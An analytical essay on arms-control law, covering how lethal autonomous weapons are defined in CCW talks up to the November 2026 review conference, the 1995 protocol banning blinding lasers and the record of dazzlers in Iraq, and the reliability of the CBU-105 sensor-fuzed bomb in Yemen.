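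A weapon can also become autonomous by malfunctioning. For example, a drone might need an operator to approve each target its software proposes, but treat a lost radio link as approval because of a programming error. If someone jams the link, the drone begins to select and attack targets alone. It is not an autonomous weapon under Lundgren and Wood's definition, because it could not do this if it functioned properly, but it is one under a capability test, because it can select and attack targets alone, although its owner may not have known this beforehand.

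A definition could cover both drones by including anything that can attack without human input, either when working properly or through a foreseeable fault. That would bring in almost every armed machine with recognition software, because it is nearly always possible to conceive of a fault that skips the approval step. It seems better to define the weapons covered by their design and to address faults in the rules that apply to them. The December draft goes some way towards this. It prohibits using a LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and calls on states to test the weapons in realistic simulations and make sure operators understand their limitations. It does not mention jammed, deceived or covered sensors, which a test could easily leave out. The rules would still not cover the drone with the faulty approval step, so the ordinary legal review of new weapons would have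 to catch the fault.

### Competing definitions

Lundgren and Wood sort existing definitions into a "standard" view, which requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets alone, and a "demanding" view, which adds further conditions. Their main example of a demanding definition comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022), who define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, is deployed to exert kinetic force, and can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention. They count the weapon as lethal if its goal is to exert that force against human beings.

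This ties "lethal" to the target and not to the outcome, and the results differ from the GGE's:

| Definition | Interceptor whose debris kills | Launcher of rubber bullets | Armed drone with painted cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE draft, December 2025 | Covered | Covered | Not covered on a strict reading |
| GGE text, September 2026 | Covered, because debris can kill | Covered, because the rounds can kill | Not covered on a strict reading |
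| Lundgren and Wood's base definition | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Taddeo and Blanchard's "lethal" category | Not covered, because it aims at objects | Covered, even if nobody dies | Covered if it can still attack |

The last entry depends on the word "or" in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which requires a weapon to identify, select or attack. A blinded drone that can still attack therefore meets the condition. The GGE requires all three abilities, and whether to include "identify" was in dispute at the September 2025 session that Varella covered. Requiring more abilities excludes more weapons. For example, a pressure mine engages whoever steps on it but can hardly be said to identify them.

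Lundgren and Wood make a good objection to defining weapons by what they are deployed to do. Under such a definition, an armed drone sent only to take pictures would stop being an autonomous weapon for that flight and become one again if its controllers switched it to attack. They are less fair in claiming that Taddeo and Blanchard's weapons would be illegal by definition because the weapons rewrite their own programming in the field. That ability is optional in the quoted definition, under which such a weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules. The definition does require the ability to change internal states, but any computer with a memory can do that.

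Lundgren and Wood's base definition leaves lethality open, so users can add it where they need it. This suits researchers, who can define their terms in each article, but a treaty needs a single definition that all its parties accept.

### What depends on the label

The GGE's text is a set of elements for a possible future agreement, so the description does not bind anyone by itself. It would matter a great deal if states turned the elements into a treaty. In August, the ICRC (2026) called the description "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged states not to weaken or narrow it.

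Escaping the label would free a weapon's owner from only some of the provisions in the December draft. Several others repeat existing law, such as the prohibition on attacking civilians, and would apply whatever the weapon was called. The label matters for the additional measures, under which states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself. States should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through learning, and make sure that they can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. If states added the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, that ban would presumably also cover only weapons that fit the description.

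Where the launcher at the fence is used may matter more than how it is classified. The draft applies within the scope of the CCW, which governs armed conflict. Police forces fire most of the world's rubber bullets, at crowds in peacetime, and the injuries Haar's team compiled come from such settings. A police launcher would therefore fall outside the draft's rules even if it regularly killed people.

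Some of the rules became weaker before adoption. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounds like a treaty, and that "should" might dilute duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. Of all the provisions, this one would have stopped such a weapon earliest, before any commander had to judge whether its sensors were reliable.

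Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that it read every "must" in the text as a reminder of states' existing duties, and that it understood the references to human judgement and control to create no new standard. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a legally binding agreement. If other governments take the same view, they could accept a broad description in September with little risk, because it had no consequences yet.

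### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW member states hold a Review Conference every five years. At the previous one, in December 2021, most governments wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking those negotiations, and counted 40 countries that had called for new law. The member states agreed only to ten days of further talks.

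Support for negotiations had grown by 2026. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that more than 70 states were ready at the March session to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from just over 40. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered the September report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, meaning an agreement that may or may not be binding.

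Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November start negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

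Delegates announced a compromise early on Saturday morning. A News reported that the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference president, Julien Thorneycroft of Switzerland, welcomed this as the launch of work on an international instrument. Campaigners complain of a "watered-down mandate" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Both accounts are accurate, because the group previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself, but voluntary guidelines would satisfy the mandate.

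States still disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. Russia repeated that it is at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the session. Russia believes that autonomous weapons can help armies comply with the law of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Austria replied at the same meeting that separate national approaches could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to letting an algorithm decide who dies, and its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that better technology cannot resolve this objection.

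The countries that lead in developing these weapons would give up the most under binding limits and have little reason to trust their rivals to comply. Critics fear that by 2028 the weapons will have spread too far to control. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them.

The CCW decides by consensus, which favours the states that want to wait. Any one of its 128 members can block a treaty by objecting, however many others support it. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could agree on clearer rules within a year or two, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the treaties on mines or cluster munitions.

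A separate treaty could also drop the word "lethal". Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, in an appeal to governments four days before the conference, described autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Under that description, nobody would have to work out whether a launcher's rounds or an interceptor's debris could kill.

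## Blinding lasers: banned against eyes, allowed against sensors

The CCW already contains a ban that depends on what a weapon's makers designed it to do. Protocol IV, adopted in Vienna in October 1995, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. It still allows armies to use lasers against cameras, gunsights and other optical equipment, although many of those lasers can also blind people. If the ban depended on capability, as the GGE's description of "lethal" weapons does, it would cover many anti-sensor lasers.

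### The four articles

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if that is only one of a weapon's combat functions. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may make and store them.

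*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how negotiators arrived at this wording. The American delegation took "specifically" to include a weapon with blinding as one function among several. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC, for which Doswald-Beck worked, urged delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

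Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding unenhanced eyes with any laser system. An earlier draft prohibited using laser beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a laser rangefinder could be charged with a war crime, so the final text places the duty on the state.

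Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot excuse aiming a laser at someone using binoculars. The laser blinds the person without damaging the binoculars, so the injury is hardly incidental. This reading of Article 3 is sensible, but Article 1 covers only blinding of unenhanced vision. Binoculars enhance vision, so a weapon designed only to blind people through them seems to fall outside the ban.

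Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to less than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet from an object to see what others see from 200 feet. John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish violations. The threshold excludes a soldier who loses all sight in one eye, and it does not account for people who lose much of their side vision.

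### How a beam injures an eye or a camera

An eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina. With a pupil 7 millimetres wide and a spot 0.02 millimetres wide, the light becomes (7/0.02)², or about 120,000, times more concentrated. A camera lens concentrates light on the image sensor in much the same way. Ordinary cameras also respond to visible and near-infrared light, which passes through the eye to the retina, so a beam that damages a camera may injure an eye at the same distance. *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser* explains that such eye injuries typically affect central vision because the eye focuses light on the central retina.

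Thermal cameras detect wavelengths much longer than those of visible light. The front of the eye absorbs these longer wavelengths, so a laser that emits them can dazzle a thermal camera without reaching anyone's retina, although a powerful one can burn the cornea.

Exposure time matters because people blink or look away from bright light within about a quarter of a second. This reflex doesn't protect them from an invisible beam or a pulse that lasts a few billionths of a second. *Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* describes ten American cases between 1984 and 2000, most of them accidental exposures to a pulsed near-infrared laser of a type common in military equipment. The patients had damaged retinas but uninjured corneas.

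The intensity of a beam also falls with distance. For a laser of power *P* whose beam spreads at an angle *θ*, measured in radians, the average intensity at a long distance *d* is about

*I* = 4*P*/(π*θ*²*d*²)

If a laser becomes harmful to the unaided eye at 69 metres, its beam is nine times as intense at 23 metres. Binoculars that magnify seven times narrow the incoming beam to one-seventh of its width, which makes it 49 times as intense, so the laser could injure someone using them at about 480 metres.

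The main difficulty with dazzlers, which are lasers meant to cause only temporary glare, is that they can still blind people. *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) reports Marshall's argument that a laser strong enough to dazzle at the end of its range would inevitably blind people nearer the source. His argument holds for a beam of fixed power. A dazzler that measures the distance and reduces its power at close range can avoid some of the danger, but it cannot adjust for binoculars it has not detected.

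Two kinds of anti-sensor attack carry much less risk to sight. An army can dazzle a camera with a beam too weak to injure an eye. It can also attack a camera whose operator watches a screen. Unlike someone looking through a gunsight, that operator is protected, because the screen can only show a white image however bright the laser is.

### American anti-sensor lasers of the 1990s

Human Rights Watch identified ten American programmes that officials said were directed against optical devices but that also appeared able to blind people. The closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 19-kilogram device mounted on a rifle. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Sanders, said the device was primarily meant to detect, jam and suppress enemy optical equipment.

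The Army's own legal review, which Human Rights Watch obtained under freedom of information law, was more explicit. It listed one of the weapon's functions as to "impair the vision" of the person operating an optical device. According to the review, soldiers using binoculars or similar optics would be dazzled at the longest ranges and could be permanently blinded within 1,000 metres.

Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that the United States approved a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes on 31 August 1995. The next day, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers specifically designed to blind unenhanced eyes permanently, so officials presumably thought the LCMS was compatible with it. On 5 October they ordered the Army to stop the programme, explaining that the Pentagon wanted to take the lead in renouncing lasers intentionally designed to blind people. Military & Aerospace Electronics'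 *Optical warfare* attributes the cancellation to the public stigma of laser weapons.

The protocol's wording might well have allowed the LCMS, since its makers could say they had designed it for use against optics. Political pressure and the wish to support a ban seem to have mattered more than the exact terms.

The Army's Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser, searched for optics with a weak beam and switched to a stronger one when it detected a reflection. The Army sent two prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but never used them, and later had no funding for production. Marines took a smaller device, Saber 203, to Somalia in early 1995, but defence officials halted its use at the last moment for "humane reasons". In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch warned that the Pentagon appeared to be converting Saber 203 and the LCMS into dazzlers, which it feared could be "blinding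 laser weapons in disguise".

In a sales leaflet quoted by Doswald-Beck, the Chinese company Norinco advertised its portable laser's ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes as a major application, and also mentioned damage to sensors. Lockheed didn't mention eyes in its description of the LCMS, though both devices could attack eyes and optics. A test based on what a weapon is designed to do is easier to apply when the manufacturer advertises the forbidden purpose than when it chooses its words carefully.

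### Dazzlers at Iraqi checkpoints

American soldiers in Iraq began using green laser dazzlers in 2006 to warn drivers who came too close. The Los Angeles Times' *A Safer Weapon, With Risks* reports that soldiers were then shooting to stop vehicles about eight times a day, and cites an estimate that about 250 innocent Iraqis had died at checkpoints in three years. A military panel found the laser could harm eyes within about 69 metres. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who commanded daily operations, defended it by saying bullets were less safe.

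Soldiers then injured themselves and one another. Stars and Stripes' *Military sees rise in eye injuries from lasers* (2009) reports that one logistics command had recorded 64 laser incidents since November 2008, which injured 45 soldiers. Two had permanent damage, and one of them became legally blind in one eye. One of the two had shone his laser through a bulletproof window, which reflected the beam into his eye. The other was in a guard tower when a laser from a passing convoy hit him. Neither injury would meet the protocol's definition of permanent blindness unless it left the soldier with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes.

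Army records probably missed many cases. Wood (2012), in *Flash -- Sizzle -- Dark Spot*, says that the Army's safety centre received 16 reports of laser eye injuries for fiscal 2009 and 2010 combined, about a third of the number that the one command documented in roughly seven months. However, the centre may have received only the more serious cases.

The military said it was not aware of any injuries to Iraqis. Stars and Stripes checked with Baghdad hospitals and human rights campaigners and found no reliable estimate. The lack of known injuries is poor evidence that no Iraqis were hurt. Soldiers could see army doctors, and their units recorded accidents, but an Iraqi driver with a blind spot in his vision had little reason to report it to the Americans. *Ocular laser bioeffects in Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Lund, Hacker and colleagues, 2008) also notes that existing retinal disorders can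 make the symptoms of laser exposure harder to identify.

As with rubber bullets, Chiarelli's comparison holds only when a soldier would otherwise shoot. In those cases the lasers may well have saved lives, and one soldier described a driver who ignored shouts but pulled over when the beam hit his windscreen. But Stars and Stripes also reported that on three patrols in Baghdad, soldiers shone lasers into windscreens for what seemed to be routine traffic control, despite guidelines that reserved this for dire circumstances. Without lasers, those soldiers would probably have shouted or used hand signals.

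Commanders responded by confiscating unapproved lasers and requiring training and accident reports. Article 2 calls for precautions of this kind, but these came about three years after the first dazzlers. The Marines, who had reported no injuries, were about to field a model that automatically dims or switches off if someone comes within 65 metres.

### Blinding drone cameras

Drones suit the protocol's exception better than tanks or gunsights did, because nobody looks directly through a drone's lens. The US Navy's Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy (ODIN) is a low-power laser that dazzles sensors. McMahon (2026), in *Navy's Directed Energy Systems Integration Lab to Train Sailors on Laser Weapons*, calls it the fleet's most prevalent directed-energy system, with seven aboard ships. The War Zone's *These Are The American Destroyers Actually Equipped With Laser Weapons* counts nine Navy destroyers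 armed with lasers since 2019. The nine probably include ships with other types of laser, since the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) lists ODIN as one of several programmes.

The destroyer USS Spruance carried ODIN during American strikes on Iran in February 2026. Laser Wars' *The Laser Weapon Quietly Watching Over the US Strikes on Iran* reports that officials would not say whether the crew had used it against any targets.

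Smaller dazzlers are less mature. Lyocon, a subsidiary of the American company NUBURU, has built a proof of concept for a rifle-mounted laser of 1 to 10 watts. New Atlas' *New laser weapon turns infantry into drone killers* repeats the claim that the laser can dazzle or destroy a drone's sensors at up to 500 metres.

At full power, such a laser could endanger eyes over much of that range. The dazzlers in Iraq had an output of several hundred milliwatts. If a 0.4-watt dazzler was harmful within 69 metres, a 10-watt laser with the same beam spread would be harmful within about 345 metres, because the hazard distance grows with the square root of the power. A wider beam would reduce this distance.

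NUBURU's indoor trial in Italy suggests that a laser may not need so much power. According to OKDIARIO's *The US has a laser that leaves enemy drones flying blind*, the company says it completely suppressed the cameras of two types of drone, and a drone's designated target walked to within 20 metres undetected. Most runs stayed within optical safety limits, and others reached up to five times those limits. The company reported consistent dazzling in every configuration, so the extra power apparently made little difference at these distances, which were at most 100 metres. These are the manufacturer's claims, and it says the system needs more safety work and outdoor testing.

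A beam that misses a drone keeps going and may hit an aircraft. The National Law Review's *US Navy Deploys Counter UAS Laser* points out that ODIN could also cause glare in a pilot's eyes. The protocol does not cover temporary glare, even if it makes a pilot crash while landing and everyone aboard dies.

The public argument in 2026 over the risk to pilots was mostly about more powerful lasers that burn drones. In February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) twice closed airspace over the Texas border after other agencies used such a laser without FAA approval. One target turned out to be a metallic balloon and another a government drone. In April, the FAA concluded that the systems posed no increased risk to the flying public. Demirjian notes in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the statement left unclear whether the lasers were physically harmless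 to aircraft or whether the finding depended on how the military deployed them. An unnamed official said the risk would be minimal even if a beam hit an aeroplane.

A dazzler that is safe only under certain procedures can become dangerous when another unit uses it differently. In November, five American departments agreed on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone technology and keeping it from interfering with aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

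### Should design decide?

The best argument for a ban based on design is that states accepted it. The ICRC had proposed a simpler rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments would not accept a ban on blinding weapons unless it specified the type, and many insisted on protecting rangefinders and target designators. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered those devices and probably failed. The protocol entered into force in July 1998. In a press release archived by the Acronym Institute, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed. This is slightly overstated, since Britain had put a dazzle sight on warships in the early 1980s, but the ban came before such weapons were common.

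Inspectors could also check a laser's design before anyone fires it, but the protocol doesn't provide for inspections. India supported an article under which states would consult each other about compliance, but negotiators dropped it, largely for lack of time. The most revealing evidence about the LCMS came from an internal Army document. The government that owns the weapon is therefore the main party able to check whether it complies with the ban.

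Critics object that the same injury can be lawful or unlawful depending on the weapon's stated purpose. In November 1995 the European Parliament welcomed the protocol but complained of loopholes for lasers that target optical systems. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told Stars and Stripes in 2009 that the line between dazzling and blinding lasers remained "disconcertingly unclear". The injuries in Iraq support this criticism, since the dazzlers were not designed to blind and better compliance with Article 1 would not have prevented any of them.

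Human Rights Watch presents the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons before they spread. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early and keep related technology legal. But armies gave up much less under the ban than they would under binding limits on autonomous weapons. Many people in the American military doubted that blinding lasers were useful, and the protocol still allowed the lasers that commanders valued most.

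States could close part of the gap by requiring any laser intended to dazzle people or sensors to stay below a set intensity at an unaided eye, at every distance at which it can fire. Inspectors could check this with a light meter, regardless of how the laser is marketed, and the Marines' automatic cut-off suggests that manufacturers could meet such a limit. Nobody proposed technical specifications in Vienna, and the ICRC itself thought that they would delay agreement considerably. The limit would not cover rangefinders, which would remain subject to Article 2, although armies can reduce that danger by buying eye-safe models, which some armies had begun to introduce by 1996.

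## Sensor-fuzed munitions: tested reliability and field results

A sensor-fuzed munition is a bomb or shell that releases smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, each with its own sensor. A submunition searches the ground below and fires if it detects something that resembles an armoured vehicle. The crew chooses where to send the munition, but nobody approves the individual shots.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty, classifies these weapons by their design, much as the protocol on blinding lasers does, while American export rules classify them by how many submunitions fail to explode. The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about the CBU-105, an American bomb used in Yemen in 2015.

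### How a submunition searches and fires

SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, ejects two submunitions over the target area. Each hangs at an angle beneath a parachute that spins it as it falls, so its sensors sweep circles over the ground. If the sensors point at an angle *θ* from the vertical, the circle swept from height *h* has a radius of

*r* = *h* tan *θ*

A sensor tilted 30 degrees from vertical at a height of 100 metres traces a circle on the ground with a radius of about 58 metres. If the submunition falls 3 metres per turn, the radius shrinks by about 1.7 metres with each turn. A tank is more than 3 metres wide, so at least one sweep should cross it. The whole search covers about a hectare.

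The submunition compares its infrared and radar readings with a target profile. If they match, the charge explodes in the air and turns a metal plate into a fast-moving slug that can pierce a vehicle's thin roof. If nothing matches, the submunition should destroy itself near the end of its fall. If that fails, its battery runs down and leaves the fuze without power.

The CBU-105 works on the same principle but carries many more submunitions. The bomb opens in mid-air and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Each canister throws out four spinning submunitions, which the manufacturer, Textron Systems, calls "skeets". The skeets use heat and a laser that measures height to detect vehicles. Heat and height are a proxy for an enemy armoured vehicle, so a civilian lorry with a warm engine may also match.

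### Five conditions for escaping the ban

The treaty, in the copy held by the United Nations, defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition that meets five conditions. *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), part of the British law that implements the treaty, reproduces them:

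1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

SMArt 155 meets all five criteria. It carries two submunitions, each weighing well over four kilograms, and its design includes the required sensors and safeguards. Germany is a party to the convention and keeps the shell in service.

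The CBU-105 fails the first condition because it carries 40 skeets. The skeets are designed to engage single targets and have both electronic safeguards, but a munition must meet every condition to be exempt from the ban. A single canister dropped by itself would carry only four skeets, so its exemption would depend on the weight of each skeet.

The World (2015) reported that the CBU-105 had appeared to avoid the ban when the treaty took effect in 2010, because Textron said its safeguards eliminated the hazard of unexploded submunitions. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Democracy Now! that America's NATO allies, nearly all of them parties to the treaty, had agreed to ban such weapons despite a possibly lower failure rate, because they considered the danger to civilians unacceptable.

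None of the five conditions includes a failure rate, so SMArt 155 would stay legal even if one submunition in ten failed, and the CBU-105 would stay banned even if none did. The limit on the number of submunitions does reduce the harm a single munition can cause, since a SMArt shell can leave at most two duds and a CBU-105 can leave 40. But 20 SMArt shells release as many submunitions as one CBU-105, so the limit gives less protection in a long barrage.

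### The 1 per cent claim

The United States has not joined the convention. Under a 2008 policy that Congress later wrote into law, it may export a cluster munition only if no more than 1 per cent of its submunitions remain unexploded "after arming", in all the conditions it is meant for. The buyer must also agree not to use the weapon where civilians are known to be present. The US government said the CBU-105 was the only cluster munition in its active inventory to meet the reliability standard, with a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent (Human Rights Watch 2016).

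Human Rights Watch cites no trial results to support this figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many skeets the testers dropped, how old the skeets were or what ground they fell on.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes a large trial. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance that *n* skeets all worked would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. To be reasonably confident, testers would need to release about 300 skeets, or eight bombs, without a dud. At the roughly $360,000 that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates paid for each bomb, the trial would cost $2.9 million. If a faulty canister disables all four of its skeets, the testers should count canisters instead, and they would need 30 bombs costing $10.8 million. Repeating the trial in desert, forest and snow would triple the cost.

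A skeet that never leaves its canister may never arm, so if "after arming" is read literally, a canister that lands with four live skeets attached would not count against the 1 per cent. But the convention's definitions, set out in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), count as remnants both munitions that failed to release their submunitions and submunitions that were released but failed to explode.

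### What investigators found in Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition began a campaign against Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch investigated five attacks with CBU-105s that year, using its own visits, witness accounts, photographs, video and a report by Amnesty International.

| Date and place | Evidence of failure | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April, al-Shaaf | None reported | None reported |
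| 27 April, al-Amar | One canister with four skeets attached, another with one | Two or three people |
| 21 May, Sanhan | At least 20 unexploded skeets, and a canister with four attached | Ten guards |
| 29 June, Amran | None reported | None reported |
| 12 December, al-Hayma | None reported | A woman and two children |

According to a briefing note by Human Rights Watch, the coalition's spokesman acknowledged only one use of the CBU-105, in Hajjah governorate in April, and denied any others. None of the five attacks was in Hajjah. Human Rights Watch attributes all five to the coalition because only the coalition was flying aircraft that could drop the bomb, which is strong evidence.

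### From a find to a failure rate

An intact skeet on the ground proves that at least one failed, and a skeet still attached to its canister shows the step at which it failed. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number dropped, which the coalition did not publish. Residents may have carried duds away or never found them, which would make the weapon look more reliable than it was. It could also look less reliable than it was, because people are more likely to photograph a strange intact object than scattered fragments, and an attack that left no remains may never attract an investigator.

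The number of duds found at a site can still contradict a claimed failure rate if that rate would require an implausible number of bombs. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the 20 duds at Sanhan would mean that about 2,000 skeets, from 50 bombs worth $18 million, were dropped on one fort. A photographer counted only 11 canisters there, which would have held 44 skeets, and a guard saw about 12 explosions. If no other canisters fell, about 45 per cent of the skeets failed. Eleven canisters must have come from at least two bombs, and if two complete bombs fell there, the failure rate would be 25 per cent.

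The figure of 20 comes from a guard loyal to the fort's owner, former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, and a politician from Saleh's party hired the photographer. The guard and the politician both had a reason to exaggerate. The photographs confirm that a canister failed to release its skeets, but they do not show how many other skeets failed or whether those had armed. Even so, the rate would be near 1 per cent only if the guard's figure were more than ten times too high.

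The finds at al-Amar are weaker evidence. A resident saw about 40 parachutes, which would mean about 40 canisters, and two canisters had failed to release all their skeets. If each canister had a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of two or more faults among 40 canisters.

Human Rights Watch (2016) reported the same fault after a February 2016 attack on a cement factory's quarry, which left a canister with two skeets still attached. The weapon had also failed multiple times during its limited use in Iraq in 2003, raising doubts about the claimed rate. Together, these finds make it unlikely that the CBU-105 performed as advertised in Yemen, but they cannot establish its true failure rate.

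The weapon would still have left dangerous duds if it had met the permitted dud rate of 1 per cent. The United States contracted to make 1,300 of the bombs for Saudi Arabia. Using all of them would release 52,000 skeets and, at that rate, leave about 520 duds.

The figure also leaves out skeets that explode in the wrong place. At al-Hayma, one hit a house, and its fragments injured a woman so badly that doctors amputated her lower leg. Because that skeet exploded, it would count as a success in a test for duds. Human Rights Watch says the weapon cannot detect people as targets, but its canisters throw skeets in all directions, and anyone nearby can be hit.

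### Why a weapon does worse in use than in trials

Unlike testers, an attacker has to use the munition on whatever ground the enemy occupies. A vehicle that is clearly warmer than the soil at dawn may be no warmer than the surrounding rocks by noon. On a steep slope, the submunition's height above the ground changes as it sweeps, so the same vehicle produces different readings on each side.

Weapons also deteriorate in storage. Batteries lose charge, seals leak and parachute fabric weakens, so trials of new bombs are a poor guide to how bombs will perform after 15 years in a hot depot. Age was probably a minor factor in Yemen, however, because the Emirates received their bombs in 2010 and the Saudi contract dates from 2013.

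The height and speed of release and the wind determine where canisters land and how long their parachutes have to open. In the December attack, witnesses saw the wind carry parachutes from the port of al-Hayma towards a village 1.5 kilometres away. A wind of 10 metres per second would move a canister only 600 metres in a minute, so either the descent took longer than a minute or some canisters opened well away from the port.

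An enemy can also increase the number of duds by hiding its vehicles. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 80 per cent of the skeets find a vehicle and explode as intended. The other 20 per cent have to destroy themselves, and 5 per cent of those fail, leaving 1 per cent of all the skeets as duds. If the enemy hides its vehicles so that only 10 per cent of the skeets find one, 90 per cent depend on self-destruction, and the dud rate rises to 4.5 per cent. Hiding vehicles will raise the dud rate whenever self-destruction is less reliable than firing at a target.

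Hiding a vehicle is sensor denial, and a skeet should respond with its fallback behaviour, destroying itself. A warm decoy is sensor deception, and the skeet fires at it. This is not counted as a dud, regardless of who or what is near the decoy.

### Legal review in practice

A legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I depends on evidence of what the weapon does, and for an autonomous weapon most of that evidence comes from trials.

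The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the review determines whether a weapon could be used lawfully. A weapon can pass because it is lawful against tanks in an empty desert, even if a commander later drops it beside a village. The result also depends on which treaties the state has joined. A German reviewer would have to reject the CBU-105 because of the number of submunitions it carries, but an American reviewer would not, because the United States is not bound by the convention.

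Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so other governments and the public rarely see one. For example, Human Rights Watch obtained the Army's review of the LCMS laser only through freedom of information law.

Reviewers may also have little time. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes new rules for American counter-drone weapons. Officials should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and they should reuse earlier approvals and test data where they can. Anyone who denies a request to use such a weapon must give written reasons. Sharing completed reviews can avoid repeated work, but it can also carry a mistake in the first review into later ones. The rules require a new safety review when a material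 change creates a new risk.

Wood and Hamilton accept that reviews are too slow for weapons that use machine learning. Armies have good reason to retrain such software on recent battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton would keep the reviews and place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that problems emerge during development. This could prevent expensive late redesigns. But companies would decide whether to take the advice, so the proposal would help mainly at firms that already want to find their weapons' faults.

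### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review to the legal one. It requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement goes further than a dud rate because testers must consider what an enemy might do to the target or the sensors.

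In the senior review before a weapon's fielding, three officials verify that:

- trials have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions
- developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and the way troops use it

A modified weapon needs another review if officials expect an enemy's countermeasures to differ substantially from those they approved it for. In principle, this rule covers a new paint scheme or decoy, but somebody in the field first has to notice that the weapon is performing worse and report it.

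The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so nobody can tell from it how reliable a weapon has to be. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. Leaving out a single limit is reasonable for a general rule, since an interceptor defending a ship and a bomb designed to find and strike lorries should not have the same threshold.

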